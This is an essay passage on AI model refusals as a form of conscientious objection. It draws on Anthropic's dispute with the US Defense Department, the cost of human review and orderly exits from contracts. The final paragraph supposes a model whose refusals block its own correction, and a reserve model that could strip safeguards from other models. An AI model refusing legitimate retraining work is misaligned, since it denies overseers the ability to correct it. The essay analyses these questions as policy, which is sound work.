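A model could pass a doubtful request to a human instead of refusing it. A similar idea came up in the negotiations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two exclusions. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility. Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain", and a commander would understandably not want to call a company in the middle of an attack.

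Draft board hearings could bring out facts that a form had missed, but claims piled up faster than officials could decide them. Volume would also be the main problem with human review of AI requests. If ChatGPT referred one user in 100,000 to a human reviewer each week, that would produce about 12,000 cases, enough to occupy 50 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per case. Referring one in 1,000 would take 5,000 reviewers. Human review is therefore practical only for rare and serious requests, or for large customers who pay for it.

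It also matters where the reviewer works. A reviewer at the developer would give the company the veto that Hegseth complained about. A reviewer at the Department could resolve ordinary misunderstandings but could not check an abuse that the Department itself had ordered. A judge or an independent inspector would be better for those requests, much as West German objectors could take their cases from panels under the Defence Ministry to an administrative court. But the court could take months over a conscript's case, and some military decisions are made in minutes, so a workable system would have to settle the permitted uses before an operation starts and leave only the exceptions to the reviewer.

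### Leaving without standing in the way

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. This resembles alternative service, because the objector declines to take part but doesn't try to stop the policy. Lin thought the Department was free to change suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, so the two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests. The former officials and Anthropic were more concerned about the penalty. Varona (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

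An orderly exit protects the developer's integrity and the customer's operations, but it does little to prevent abuse if a less scrupulous supplier can take over. German conscription survived for decades partly because objectors worked in hospitals instead of obstructing the army. A developer that wants to stop a policy, not just avoid taking part in it, has to persuade its competitors or the legislature.

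Drafts were safest from mass objection when they had spare men. A developer could likewise keep a second model in reserve, trained not to refuse retraining work, in case the first model's refusals block its own correction. But unlike a spare conscript, a model built never to refuse could not turn down an outrageous order. Whoever controlled it could use it to strip the safeguards from other models, so the developer would need to require several people's approval before anyone could run it.
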